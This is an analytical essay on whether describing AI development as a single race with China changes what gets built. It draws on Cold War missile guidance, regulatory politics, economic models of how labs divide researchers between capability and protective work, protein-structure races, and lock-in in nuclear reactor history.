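Nuclear missiles, unlike nuclear power, were a race in the sense that people claim for AI, or at least both superpowers treated them as one. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of how American and Soviet engineers made the missiles accurate. Of these cases, it is the most useful to critics of the AI race because it shows people choosing a technology's direction during a rivalry that nobody doubts was real.

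MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate where a powerful institution wanted accuracy and could pay for it, not simply because technology improves, as most people assume. How much anyone wanted it depended on the target. A warhead aimed at a city does not have to land within a hundred metres of a chosen point, but one aimed at a missile silo does, because a silo can withstand everything except a very close explosion. The standard measure of a warhead's power against a silo is its explosive yield raised to the power of two thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. This makes guidance an excellent investment for anyone who wants to destroy silos, but close to a waste for anyone who wants only to threaten cities.

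The US Navy and Air Force had the same enemy but at first put different weight on missile accuracy. The Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, mainly to retaliate against cities, and cared more about getting it to sea quickly than about precision. The Air Force came to stress attacks on Soviet forces, and paid for ever finer gyroscopes and accelerometers, the instruments that track a missile's motion. The Navy did not fully commit to destroying hardened targets until a later submarine missile, Trident II. Airlines bought navigation systems based on the same principle, but once these were accurate enough to cross an ocean, airlines wanted them cheaper and more reliable, and engineers developed them accordingly.

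MacKenzie's case meets one of the tests well because both services faced the same rival, so the Soviet threat alone cannot explain why their missiles differed. He also suggested that belief in steadily improving accuracy helped to bring the improvement about, since each side spent money on the assumption that accuracy would rise anyway.

It is less clear that descriptions made the difference. The Air Force grew more interested in attacking silos partly because submarines were harder to find and destroy than its own missiles, which threatened its claim to be the core of the deterrent. Early submarine missiles could not attack silos, so the doctrine suited the Air Force, which promoted it. The evidence is strong that rivalry leaves room for choice, but only moderate that the way people describe a rivalry determines what they choose.

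The Cold War rivalry between the superpowers was at least as intense as today's competition with China, yet institutions within it pursued different goals. This is a problem for one common defence of the AI race, that competition with China leaves no option except building the most capable general model as fast as possible.

### Questions that nobody pays anyone to answer

A description can also affect what gets built by leaving things out. Scott Frickel and colleagues, in *Undone Science* (2010), use the term "undone science" for research that institutions leave unfunded or ignore, although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. They argue that the gaps follow a pattern, in which governments and industries set research agendas and the questions that go unanswered are often those whose answers would mainly help people outside those institutions.

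Air pollution beside chemical plants is one example. Residents have used cheap sampling buckets to collect air during a release, when the smell is strongest. Official air standards mostly concern averages over a day or a year, so a high reading from a few minutes did not prove a violation, and officials could set it aside. Because the standards mostly didn't cover short peaks, researchers had little reason to study how those peaks affect health, and without such studies there was little basis for changing the standards.

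Something similar could happen in AI. In a race, the natural measurement is whether one side's model beats the other's, and leaderboards report this every month. A way for outsiders to confirm what a company had trained on its chips would not move anyone up a leaderboard. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 paper in which researchers from universities and industry complained that AI evaluation focuses too much on broad claims about general intelligence and too little on measures relevant to the real world.

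Undone science is hard to prove, though. A huge number of questions receive no research, many of them because nobody has a promising idea of how to answer them. The air pollution case is good evidence because the residents had an instrument and samples, and we can identify the rule that got in their way. A comparable case for AI would need a verification project that was technically ready, a funder that refused it, and some record of the reason. It would also need to show that the race was the reason, whereas the nearest historical examples involve ordinary industrial interests and regulatory habit.

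### How race talk meets regulation

A way of describing AI can change what gets built most directly by changing the law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month saved in developing AI does more for national security than reducing any risk through oversight, so governments should win the race first and regulate later. Legislators who accept this stop weighing a rule's benefits against its drawbacks, because any rule that slows developers seems to help the enemy.

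Announcing a 2025 Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state regulation could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England is to meet again.

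Much of the benefit of a protective tool goes to people other than its buyer, so a company may have little reason to pay for one until a rule requires it. If the law requires DNA synthesis companies to check each order for dangerous sequences, they all need screening software. If a developer must prove to an auditor which model it is running, it needs something like the attestation that secure chips already provide. Defeating such a rule also removes these customers, so investors have less reason to back the companies that would have sold to them.

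The best evidence for this step comes from environmental policy. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. The review is fairly good evidence because it draws on many studies and includes weak effects as well as strong ones. Abiri overstates the case in saying that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, since both companies also depended on better batteries, and BYD on Chinese industrial policy.

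The evidence that race talk itself defeats the rules is weaker. Technology companies resisted regulation long before the AI race, and Abiri acknowledges that the pattern extends beyond AI. Without China to point to, the same companies would presumably have talked about jobs and compliance costs. The race argument also doesn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters had argued forcefully about competition with China.

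Even so, race talk probably has some effect of its own. An argument about compliance costs appeals mainly to people who already care about the industry, while an argument about national survival can persuade a legislator who dislikes Silicon Valley. One test would be to look at legislators who have no AI companies in their districts and receive no donations from them. If these legislators vote against AI rules more often when the debate turns to China, the framing probably influences votes. If only the industry's usual allies do, it has little effect.

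China provides a partial check, because its politics and companies are so different. In July 2023 its regulators issued final rules on generative AI, which Reuters judged far less onerous than the draft. The regulators dropped a requirement for advance licences and an unrealistic demand that outputs be true, but kept compulsory security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri reads the softening as China's own, narrower version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but notes that Beijing's deliberations are closed, so outsiders have to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts. The regulators may simply have listened to companies that said the draft was unworkable.

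Race talk probably weakens rules that slow a country's own developers and strengthens rules that hinder a rival, support monitoring for threats or protect the state. The Chinese rules that survived serve political control, and they create demand for content filters. In the United States, the race argument helped produce the export controls on chips, which are among the most demanding rules any government has imposed on the AI industry. Anthropic asked Washington to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and in the same submission urged federal agencies to develop the ability to assess powerful AI systems quickly. If this pattern holds, some protective tools lose customers while others gain them, and the net effect depends on which kind a country needs more.

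### Promises that came to nothing

All of these cases share a weakness, because scholars tend to choose technologies that attracted enough attention to leave a record. Someone who studies only promises that became programmes will overestimate how often that happens. Brown described biotechnology as a field that swung between hype and disappointment, sometimes in quick succession. A theory of how promises shape technology also needs to account for the many promises that fail.

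The hydrogen car shows that expectations about a technology can shift research budgets without determining what people drive. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research, and large carmakers were building prototypes and talking confidently about the car of the future. Most buyers of cars without petrol engines still chose battery-powered ones.

An earlier race over AI ended similarly. In the 1980s the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly out of anxiety that Japan would dominate the field. The AI Now Institute calls it a failure on its own terms, and blames a reliance on more computing power and data instead of scientific breakthroughs. Today's models have succeeded using vastly more of both, so that lesson about method no longer holds up well. The programme is more useful as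 evidence that describing AI as a race can lead a government to spend a lot of public money whether or not the technology is ready. But we can't tell how much of the spending came from the description and how much from the competition itself, because Japan really had launched a large computing project.

Drawing on genetics and nuclear energy, Joly and Le Renard (2021) argue that a technological promise takes hold by making the technology seem necessary and coordinating the expectations of many participants. That would make the single-race framing unusually strong, since governments, investors and companies all use some version of it, and each can point to the others as proof. It would also make the framing fragile, because if some participants stopped believing it, others could follow. How much that would matter depends partly on whether the choices already made had become hard to reverse.

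A better study would start before anyone knew the outcome. It would include every technology that a government described as a race during some period, along with comparable ones that it did not, whether or not they succeeded. It would record the share of spending that went to protective work before and after the description took hold. Critics could still object that governments use race language for technologies that are already more important or more dangerous than the rest, an objection that experiments on framing avoid.

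The American government created something close to a natural experiment in September 2026 when it renamed AI "super intelligence", because the word changed while the rival and the technology stayed the same. The name may have had an effect if, over the next few years, federal calls for research proposals shift towards larger general models and away from security and verification in agencies that adopted the term early and thoroughly, but not in those that adopted it late or grudgingly. If the calls look much the same in both groups, it probably had none. Agencies that embraced the term probably already had different priorities, which would complicate the comparison, but their budget requests from before September would show what those priorities were.

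## Why would rivals for one prize underinvest in protective tools?

Even if its managers never use the word "race", an AI laboratory has to decide how many researchers should work on stronger models and how many on security, privacy or ways for outsiders to check its claims. Money influences that decision as well as language. If rivals are chasing one large prize that goes to whoever is ahead, economic theory gives several reasons to expect too little protective work, and a few reasons to expect more than critics of the race suppose.

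### What inventors choose to work on

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two main forces that influence which kinds of technology people invent. Under the market-size effect, inventors favour the technology with more users, because each invention then sells more widely. Under the price effect, they favour whatever is scarce and therefore expensive. If buyers can easily replace one product with the other, they mostly respond to a shortage by switching, and the market-size effect is stronger. If they can't, the shortage raises the price sharply, and inventors favour the scarce product.

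*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews evidence for both effects. After American health policy enlarged the market for several vaccines between 1986 and 1993, clinical trials of those vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. After the Dust Bowl ruined soil across the American Midwest, agricultural inventors shifted towards the crops that had suffered most, which is consistent with the price effect.

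For AI, the two effects probably work in opposite directions. The market-size effect favours capability, because a general model has customers in every industry, while a device that proves to an inspector what a data centre has been computing has very few. The price effect could favour protection. Cheap, capable AI makes attacks plentiful and good defences scarce, and a company with an unpatched server can't make up for it by buying a more capable chatbot. Fast progress in capability could therefore raise the price of defences and draw inventors towards them without government help. But a high price attracts inventors only if somebody pays it, and much of the benefit of a protective tool goes to people who never bought it.

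Acemoglu's 2023 paper models a market that leaves out such effects on other people. A fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies, each going wherever an invention earns the most, until both kinds of work pay equally well. Harm to bystanders isn't part of anyone's earnings, so it doesn't affect how the scientists divide themselves between the technologies, even though it should affect this a great deal.

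Suppose only one of the technologies does harm and both sell at the same profit margin. The best ratio of the harmful technology to the other is then the actual ratio multiplied by (1 − τ)^k, where τ is the share of the harmful technology's value that the harm cancels. The exponent k is larger when buyers can easily switch between the technologies, and when past inventions in a field make the next ones easier.

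Acemoglu applies this to automation, where the harm is the loss to workers who are pushed out of well-paid jobs. He puts this harm, τ, at 0.07, and his estimates imply a k of about 2.8. The best ratio of automation to other technologies is then 0.82 times the actual one, so a 7 per cent harm justifies an 18 per cent cut in the ratio. In energy, where he uses patents for clean and dirty cars, τ is 0.13 and the best ratio is less than half the actual one. Small unpriced effects can therefore greatly change which technologies are invented, because researchers respond strongly to profit.

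Profit margins can also tilt invention away from prevention. Acemoglu estimates that companies selling treatments for people who are already ill charge 170 per cent above cost, against 46 per cent for companies in prevention, and that this difference alone makes the ratio of curative to preventive invention more than twice what it should be. His separate comparison of 71 medical technologies suggests that prevention yields about 60 per cent more healthy life per dollar. Defensive tools resemble prevention because the buyer has to pay before anything goes wrong. Acemoglu asks readers to treat all his estimates with caution, and nobody has produced comparable ones for AI security or verification.

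None of these distortions depends on anyone believing in a race. Acemoglu does discuss beliefs, under the heading of visions and fads. An industry may convince itself that only one path is feasible, and researchers may win more prestige by matching human performance than by building tools that help people. The single-race framing belongs among these beliefs, which he represents as mistaken estimates of how productive each line of research is. He doesn't try to measure these mistakes, because it is hard to know in advance whether enthusiasm for a field is a fad.

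### Too many people on the exciting problem

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) assumes that the number of researchers is fixed and that inventors capture the full value of what they invent. It still finds that too many researchers crowd into "hot" areas, those with the highest expected return.

In their small example, there are two researchers and two open problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. The second researcher to join the more valuable problem raises the chance of a solution by only 1/8, which is worth 0.375. But that researcher can expect half of the joint winnings, or 0.75. The other 0.375 comes from a reduction in the colleague's expected winnings.

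Now suppose the two researchers work for two periods and move on when they solve something. Together they can expect 2.5 if both start on the valuable problem and about 2.55 if they split up. Splitting is slightly better for the pair, but each does better by joining the other on the valuable problem, with an expected 1.25 against about 0.9 for working on the lesser problem alone. A planner would also be in less of a hurry than the researchers, because a good problem left open this year can still be solved next year, while a competitor has no reason to save it for somebody else.

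The loss in this example is tiny. With a wider spread of problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one, before counting the effects over time, which they think are much larger. Patents can't correct this because they reward people who have solved a problem, and nobody owns an unsolved one.

If larger general models are the hot area in AI, the theory gives a reason to expect too few people elsewhere, including in protective work. It applies less well to a few big laboratories than to a crowd of independent researchers, because a company that runs ten projects bears some of the loss when they duplicate one another. The theory would also predict too many researchers in AI security if investors decided it was the next big thing.

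### Two laboratories and one prize

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Two labs have 100 researchers each, and each lab divides its people between capability and protective work. They compete for a prize worth V, and each expects a share of it equal to its share of all the capability researchers. Every protective researcher, in whichever lab, is worth 0.75 to both labs, because a safer industry benefits everyone in it. If a lab has x people on capability and s on protection, and its rival has x′ and s′, the lab receives:

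V·x/(x + x′) + 0.75(s + s′)

When a lab moves one more person from protection to capability, it loses 0.75 and gains V·x′/(x + x′)², where V is the value of the prize and x and x′ are the numbers of people the lab and its rival have working on capability. If the labs are evenly matched, the gain is V/(4x). Suppose each lab has 100 people, all working on capability. If V is 400, the last person moved brought in 1, which is more than 0.75, so neither lab wants to move anyone back. If V is 200, that person brought in only 0.5, so both labs move people to protection until 200/(4x) equals 0.75, which leaves each with about 67 people on capability and 33 on protection. Neither lab does any protective work if V is 300 or more.

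| Prize for capability | Prize for protection | Capability researchers per lab | Protective researchers per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | none | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | none | 67 | 33 |
| 400 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 300 | 100 | 57 | 43 |

Two evenly matched labs gain nothing as a pair from all this capability work, because they split the prize of 400 equally whether each has a hundred people on capability or one. With everyone on capability, each lab receives 200. If each kept one person on capability and put 99 on protection, each would receive about 349. But a lab that then moved all its people back to capability would collect about 470 and leave its rival with 78, so the arrangement would need something to stop either lab from doing this.

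The third row adds a second prize of 100, which the labs share according to their protective staff. Each lab again puts 33 people on protection, so adding a second prize a quarter the size of the first increases protective work as much as halving the first prize. In the last row, the second prize is taken out of the first instead of added to it, and each lab puts 43 people on protection.

In these calculations, V is the prize's value as the labs estimate it. Suppose the prize is really worth 200, but both labs think it is worth 400 because they expect whoever reaches AGI first to win for good. They put everyone on capability and receive 100 each. With a correct estimate, they would have received 150 each. Only their belief about the prize differs between the two cases, so the single-race framing could have an effect separate from the competition itself.

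In this example, one lab's overestimate of the prize leads the other lab to move staff off protection only if it changes that lab's own estimate. If only one lab overestimates the prize, it puts everyone on capability, and the other puts about 37 people on protection, slightly more than before, because there is less to gain from chasing a rival that has committed its whole staff.

The example also assumes that capability research has no value to society and only moves the prize from one lab to the other. That is clearly too harsh, since people use AI to write software and look for drugs. If each capability researcher also produced a benefit for the public, the labs would act just as before, because none of that benefit reaches them. A protective researcher is worth 1.5 to the two labs together. Putting everyone on capability is still a mistake if a capability researcher is worth less than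 that to the public, but if the researcher is worth more, it is the right result unless protection also has large benefits outside the labs. Whether rivals underinvest in protective tools therefore depends on what stronger models are worth, as well as on the structure of the race.

### Models of an AI race

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team is tempted to skimp on them to finish first. The danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each dislikes the thought of a rival winning. It grows most when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another, because a team that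 knows it is just behind also knows how much caution it has to give up to get ahead.

The single-race framing would affect this model through enmity. A government that expects a rival's victory to bring permanent domination feels far more enmity than one that expects to buy the rival's product a few months later. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, however, the level of enmity is taken as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model also leaves out why the players invest. In their version, two countries choose between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first looks larger than the risk. When the risk looks larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes easier to sustain.

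Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) write in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that belief in a race narrative, "whether real or not", may lead people to cut corners. In their model, a team that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains, and teams copy strategies that succeed. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a team 50 per cent faster. If the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent, teams choose safety of their own accord. If it is below 33 per cent, ignoring safety is better even for the group. Between the two, everyone would be better off with safe development, but teams drift towards unsafe development.

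This result holds when the prize is large compared with what teams earn along the way, which is how people who believe in a single finish line see AI. But a disaster in this model hurts only the team that took the risk. If it also hurt bystanders, teams would take more risk than is good for everyone over a wider range of conditions.

Not every model favours a more even contest. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rivals that divide computing power between performance and safety. When safety gets harder as systems improve, evenly matched rivals neglect it, whereas a developer with a big enough lead can be careful. In principle, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can reduce the risk of disaster to any desired level, which gives some support to Amodei's "entente" strategy. But a modest subsidy often makes things worse, because it can intensify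 the competition without ending it. The conflict between safety and performance disappears if customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

### How much faster do rivals go?

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI outperforming the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule limits how much computing power each lab puts into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

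The 18 months are an assumption. Gan takes them, and the 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strongly the market must reward early arrival for three self-interested labs to choose that share. His estimate of how far a common rule would slow the labs therefore depends on the market rewarding early arrival that strongly.

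Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk, measured as the hazard that builds up over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 per cent, which reflects only the labs' impatience. A racing lab requires about 8.3 per cent. Impatience again accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 or so comes from the contest for the prize.

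Rivals can underinvest in protective tools even when the contest is not very decisive. In the fitted model, a lab with a year's head start over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, up from a third when all three are level. That is a useful advantage but far from a guaranteed win. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research and take 29 months to finish. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 per cent and take under 15 months. Judging by these figures, race talk could speed labs up considerably if it persuades them that arriving first matters more than it does.

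Gan's model is less informative about protective work itself, because it fixes every lab's safety share at 5 per cent of computing power, so capability research takes computing power from customers rather than from safety. Gan also tests a requirement that every lab spend 25 per cent on safety. Racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4 per cent. Similarly, when safety research becomes more productive, the labs lose between a quarter and a third of the gain by going faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that September's voluntary White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow anyone down.

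The results are sensitive to the starting assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent, but the contest explains less of the gap and the labs' neglect of the danger they create for others explains more. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and that half of it needs no dedicated computing power. These assumptions make delay very valuable, which people who want to go faster usually dispute.

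If every lab published each capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the race would end. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh the full danger of its own work. The labs would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, without any rule requiring it. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. Foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, can also read what they publish.

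### A race that left records

The models above show what could happen if their assumptions hold. The best measurements of how racing affects research quality come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually want to be the first to publish each one. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how finely the data resolve the positions of the atoms.

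Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Proteins predicted to attract more attention drew more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced worse structures. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of bringing the poor structures up to standard at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

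Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would also produce poorer structures. Hill and Stein checked this with scientists in large consortia whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's importance and hurried, poorer work was much weaker. The same proteins should be just as hard for everybody, so the race to publish is the more likely explanation. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this evidence is good but weaker than an experiment.

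*Scooped!*, Hill and Stein's other paper on the same archive, examines races in which two teams had worked on the same structure without knowing it. The losing team's paper was 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received 20 per cent fewer citations, but it still got about 45 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated the penalty for coming second, which is the same mistake that the two labs make in the worked example.

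The evidence from biology applies less directly to AI than it first appears to, because biologists who hurried did the same work less carefully, whereas the complaint about AI is that people neglect a different kind of work. A lab in a hurry might release a poorly tested model and still pay for excellent security. But careful testing and protective tools both take time that a team could spend on getting ahead, so a similar pressure probably acts on both.

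### Does race money enlarge the pool?

Each lab in the worked example always has 100 researchers. Hopenhayn and Squintani also fix the number of researchers, as does Acemoglu. But if people believe a prize is enormous, they invest more in winning it, and some of that money could pay for protective work that nobody would otherwise have funded.

If the prize in the example rises from 200 to 400 and each lab grows from 100 researchers to 200, each lab has 133 people on capability and 67 on protection. The protective share is still a third, but the number of people doubles. If the labs grow only to 150, each has 17 people on protection, about half the original 33. Keeping all 33 would take 167 researchers per lab. So a bigger prize can lead to more protective work, but only if the workforce grows fast enough.

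Defence research gives some reason for optimism. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2021) studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France. Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, so the economists used changes in military research budgets, which depend more on international politics than on any one industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by around 5 per cent. This effect, known as crowding in, came from money that governments spent largely because of rivalry with other states.

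Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country can't quickly train more physicists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that when American federal research spending rose, a good part of the increase went into higher pay for existing scientists, especially in fields close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Higher pay also raises costs for other employers of these scientists, including firms that receive no government money.

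Both findings can be true, because spending across an industry can rise much faster than the number of qualified people, and Moretti and his colleagues measured spending. For AI, this suggests that the harm falls mainly on protective projects that need the same scarce people as the leading laboratories. A university group working on AI security has to compete with the laboratories' salaries, while a team that monitors disease outbreaks mostly doesn't and may gain from cheaper AI. The pool of qualified people can grow a good deal over ten years, so a long race is less likely than a short one to leave protective work understaffed.

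AI systems that do research may ease the shortage of researchers, but they need computing power, which is also scarce. Gan points out that the same chips are used to train new models, serve customers and run safety research. If capability researchers can always use another chip productively, protective work will still have to compete for chips, however many there are.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

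Supporters of racing also reply that some protective work may be impossible without the most capable models, an argument that would hold even if the pool were fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons for this view before arguing against it. Researchers need very capable systems to study how to control them, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over. Capable systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated researcher at about human level and use it to help align more powerful systems. If both reasons are right, slowing down capability also slows down safety research, and the delay achieves little.

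Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer who is able to stop. Tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden aims and forecasts of what the next model will do produce warnings. A company that would release its model despite any warning gains little from these tools, and a race makes it harder to hold back a release. Methods for safely using a model that nobody fully trusts have a similar limit, because most researchers who develop them expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability.

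They also argue that racing leaves less time to learn from each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next one replaces it, so they reach each new level of capability knowing less than they would have. Competition also gives companies a reason to put their human and automated researchers on capability rather than safety. OpenAI disbanded its alignment team in 2024, after reportedly failing to give it the fifth of the company's computing power that it had promised.

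The argument about time is sound if the amount of safety work done each month stays the same, but weaker if racing also brings in much more money and computing power. A lab that spends half as long with each generation of models but runs three times as many safety experiments a month will know more at each level. The question is then again how large the pool of resources is and what share goes to protection. But legislation, negotiations between governments and public debate take months or years however many chips are available, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that addressing several of the gravest risks depends on them.

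The two reasons for needing frontier models apply to some protective tools much more than to others. They are strongest for research on AI systems themselves, which can't be studied until somebody builds them. They also apply to automatic software patching, because a model that is better at finding flaws directly helps the people who fix them. Encrypted computation depends on mathematics and fast hardware, so its designers can make progress without stronger models, though such models might help. The same is true of attestation. Verification tools are also most useful if they are ready before the systems they are meant to check, so waiting for the frontier to advance before building them would defeat much of their purpose.

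## Can an early direction of development become hard to reverse?

A protective tool that arrives late can still provide most of its benefit if people can easily switch to it. If they can't, they may never adopt it. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where an early choice of technology persists because switching has become difficult, even if another technology would now be better. Lock-in matters here because without it, a government could let companies race for a few years and buy the missing tools afterwards.

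### How a worse technology can win

Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how lock-in can happen even when every buyer makes a sensible choice. In his example, two technologies do the same job, and each improves as more people adopt it. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 with each adoption.

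| Earlier adopters | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A because it offers a payoff of 10, compared with 4 from B. That purchase raises A's payoff to 10.1 while B's stays at 4, so the second buyer also chooses A. Later buyers never have a reason to choose B either. After a hundred purchases, the next buyer gets 20 from A, but would have gotten 34 from B if B had been bought a hundred times instead.

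The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that how large a group must be to do better with B than with A depends on who benefits from the improvements. On a telephone network, early users gain whenever somebody new joins, so a group of more than 30 would be better off with B. If buyers are stuck with the version they bought, early adopters of B do worse so that later ones can do better, and the group as a whole gains from choosing B only if it has more than 61 members.

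In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur gave buyers different tastes and let chance decide the order in which they arrive. Suppose half of them value A by 2 more than B, the other half value B by 2 more than A, and each purchase adds 0.1 to the value of the technology bought. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, everybody chooses A from then on, including the people who naturally prefer B. On average, one technology gets that lead after about 440 purchases, when the split could be as close as 231 to 210. An observer who knew all the payoffs could be sure that one technology would take over, but couldn't predict which one.

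Technologies improve with use for several reasons. Arthur's example is learning by using, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in the air. Larger production runs spread fixed costs over more units. Workers learn one system, and employers then buy what their workers know. Douglas Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* notes that compatible equipment also helps, since a railway gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. Some technologies, such as hydroelectric power, get worse with use because builders take the best dam sites first.

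All four reasons apply to AI chips. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming graphics processors, in 2007. Since then, researchers have written their tools for it, universities have taught it, and data-centre owners have designed power and cooling around the chips that run it.

### The reactor that the Navy needed

The closest precedent is the nuclear reactor. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow neutrons. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses their history to illustrate Arthur's theory. It reports that light water was reputed to be the inferior technology and attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy.

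After the Second World War, engineers had several workable ideas for nuclear reactors. A reactor could use heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, or graphite with gas as the coolant, or liquid sodium. The US Navy needed a compact reactor to drive submarines, and Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the programme, tried two designs. The *Nautilus*, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, had a light-water reactor. The *Seawolf* used sodium, which caused leaks, and the Navy later replaced the reactor with a light-water one.

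Civilian nuclear power came next, and officials described it as a race. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear technology, warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant two years later. The commission's quickest way to get its own plant was to adapt a reactor the Navy had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The adapted reactor started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957.

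A lot of public money followed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), federal policy aimed to provide cheap energy and keep the country competitive in atomic technology. The Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war and about a tenth by the early 1960s. It spent an average of around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors, though by no means all of that went to light water designs. The government also limited what operators would have to pay after an accident. The department's study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as the commission's entire civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, but describes the estimate as highly uncertain.

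Light-water reactors gained other advantages over time. They need enriched uranium, which the United States could supply cheaply from plants it had built for bombs. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse, both Navy contractors, sold complete power stations at fixed prices. They lost a lot of money on these sales, but the stations gave builders and utilities more experience with light water than with any other design. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for light water in 1969. Canada stayed with heavy water, and Britain stayed with gas cooling until the 1980s.

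The light-water reactor's early lead is well documented, but it is harder to say whether the world lost much by it. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped to develop the reactor, wrote in his memoir *The First Nuclear Era* (1994) that the Navy favoured it because it was compact and simple, and that cost and safety in power stations had nothing to do with the choice. Weinberg was not a neutral witness, since he had spent years promoting a rival, the molten-salt reactor.

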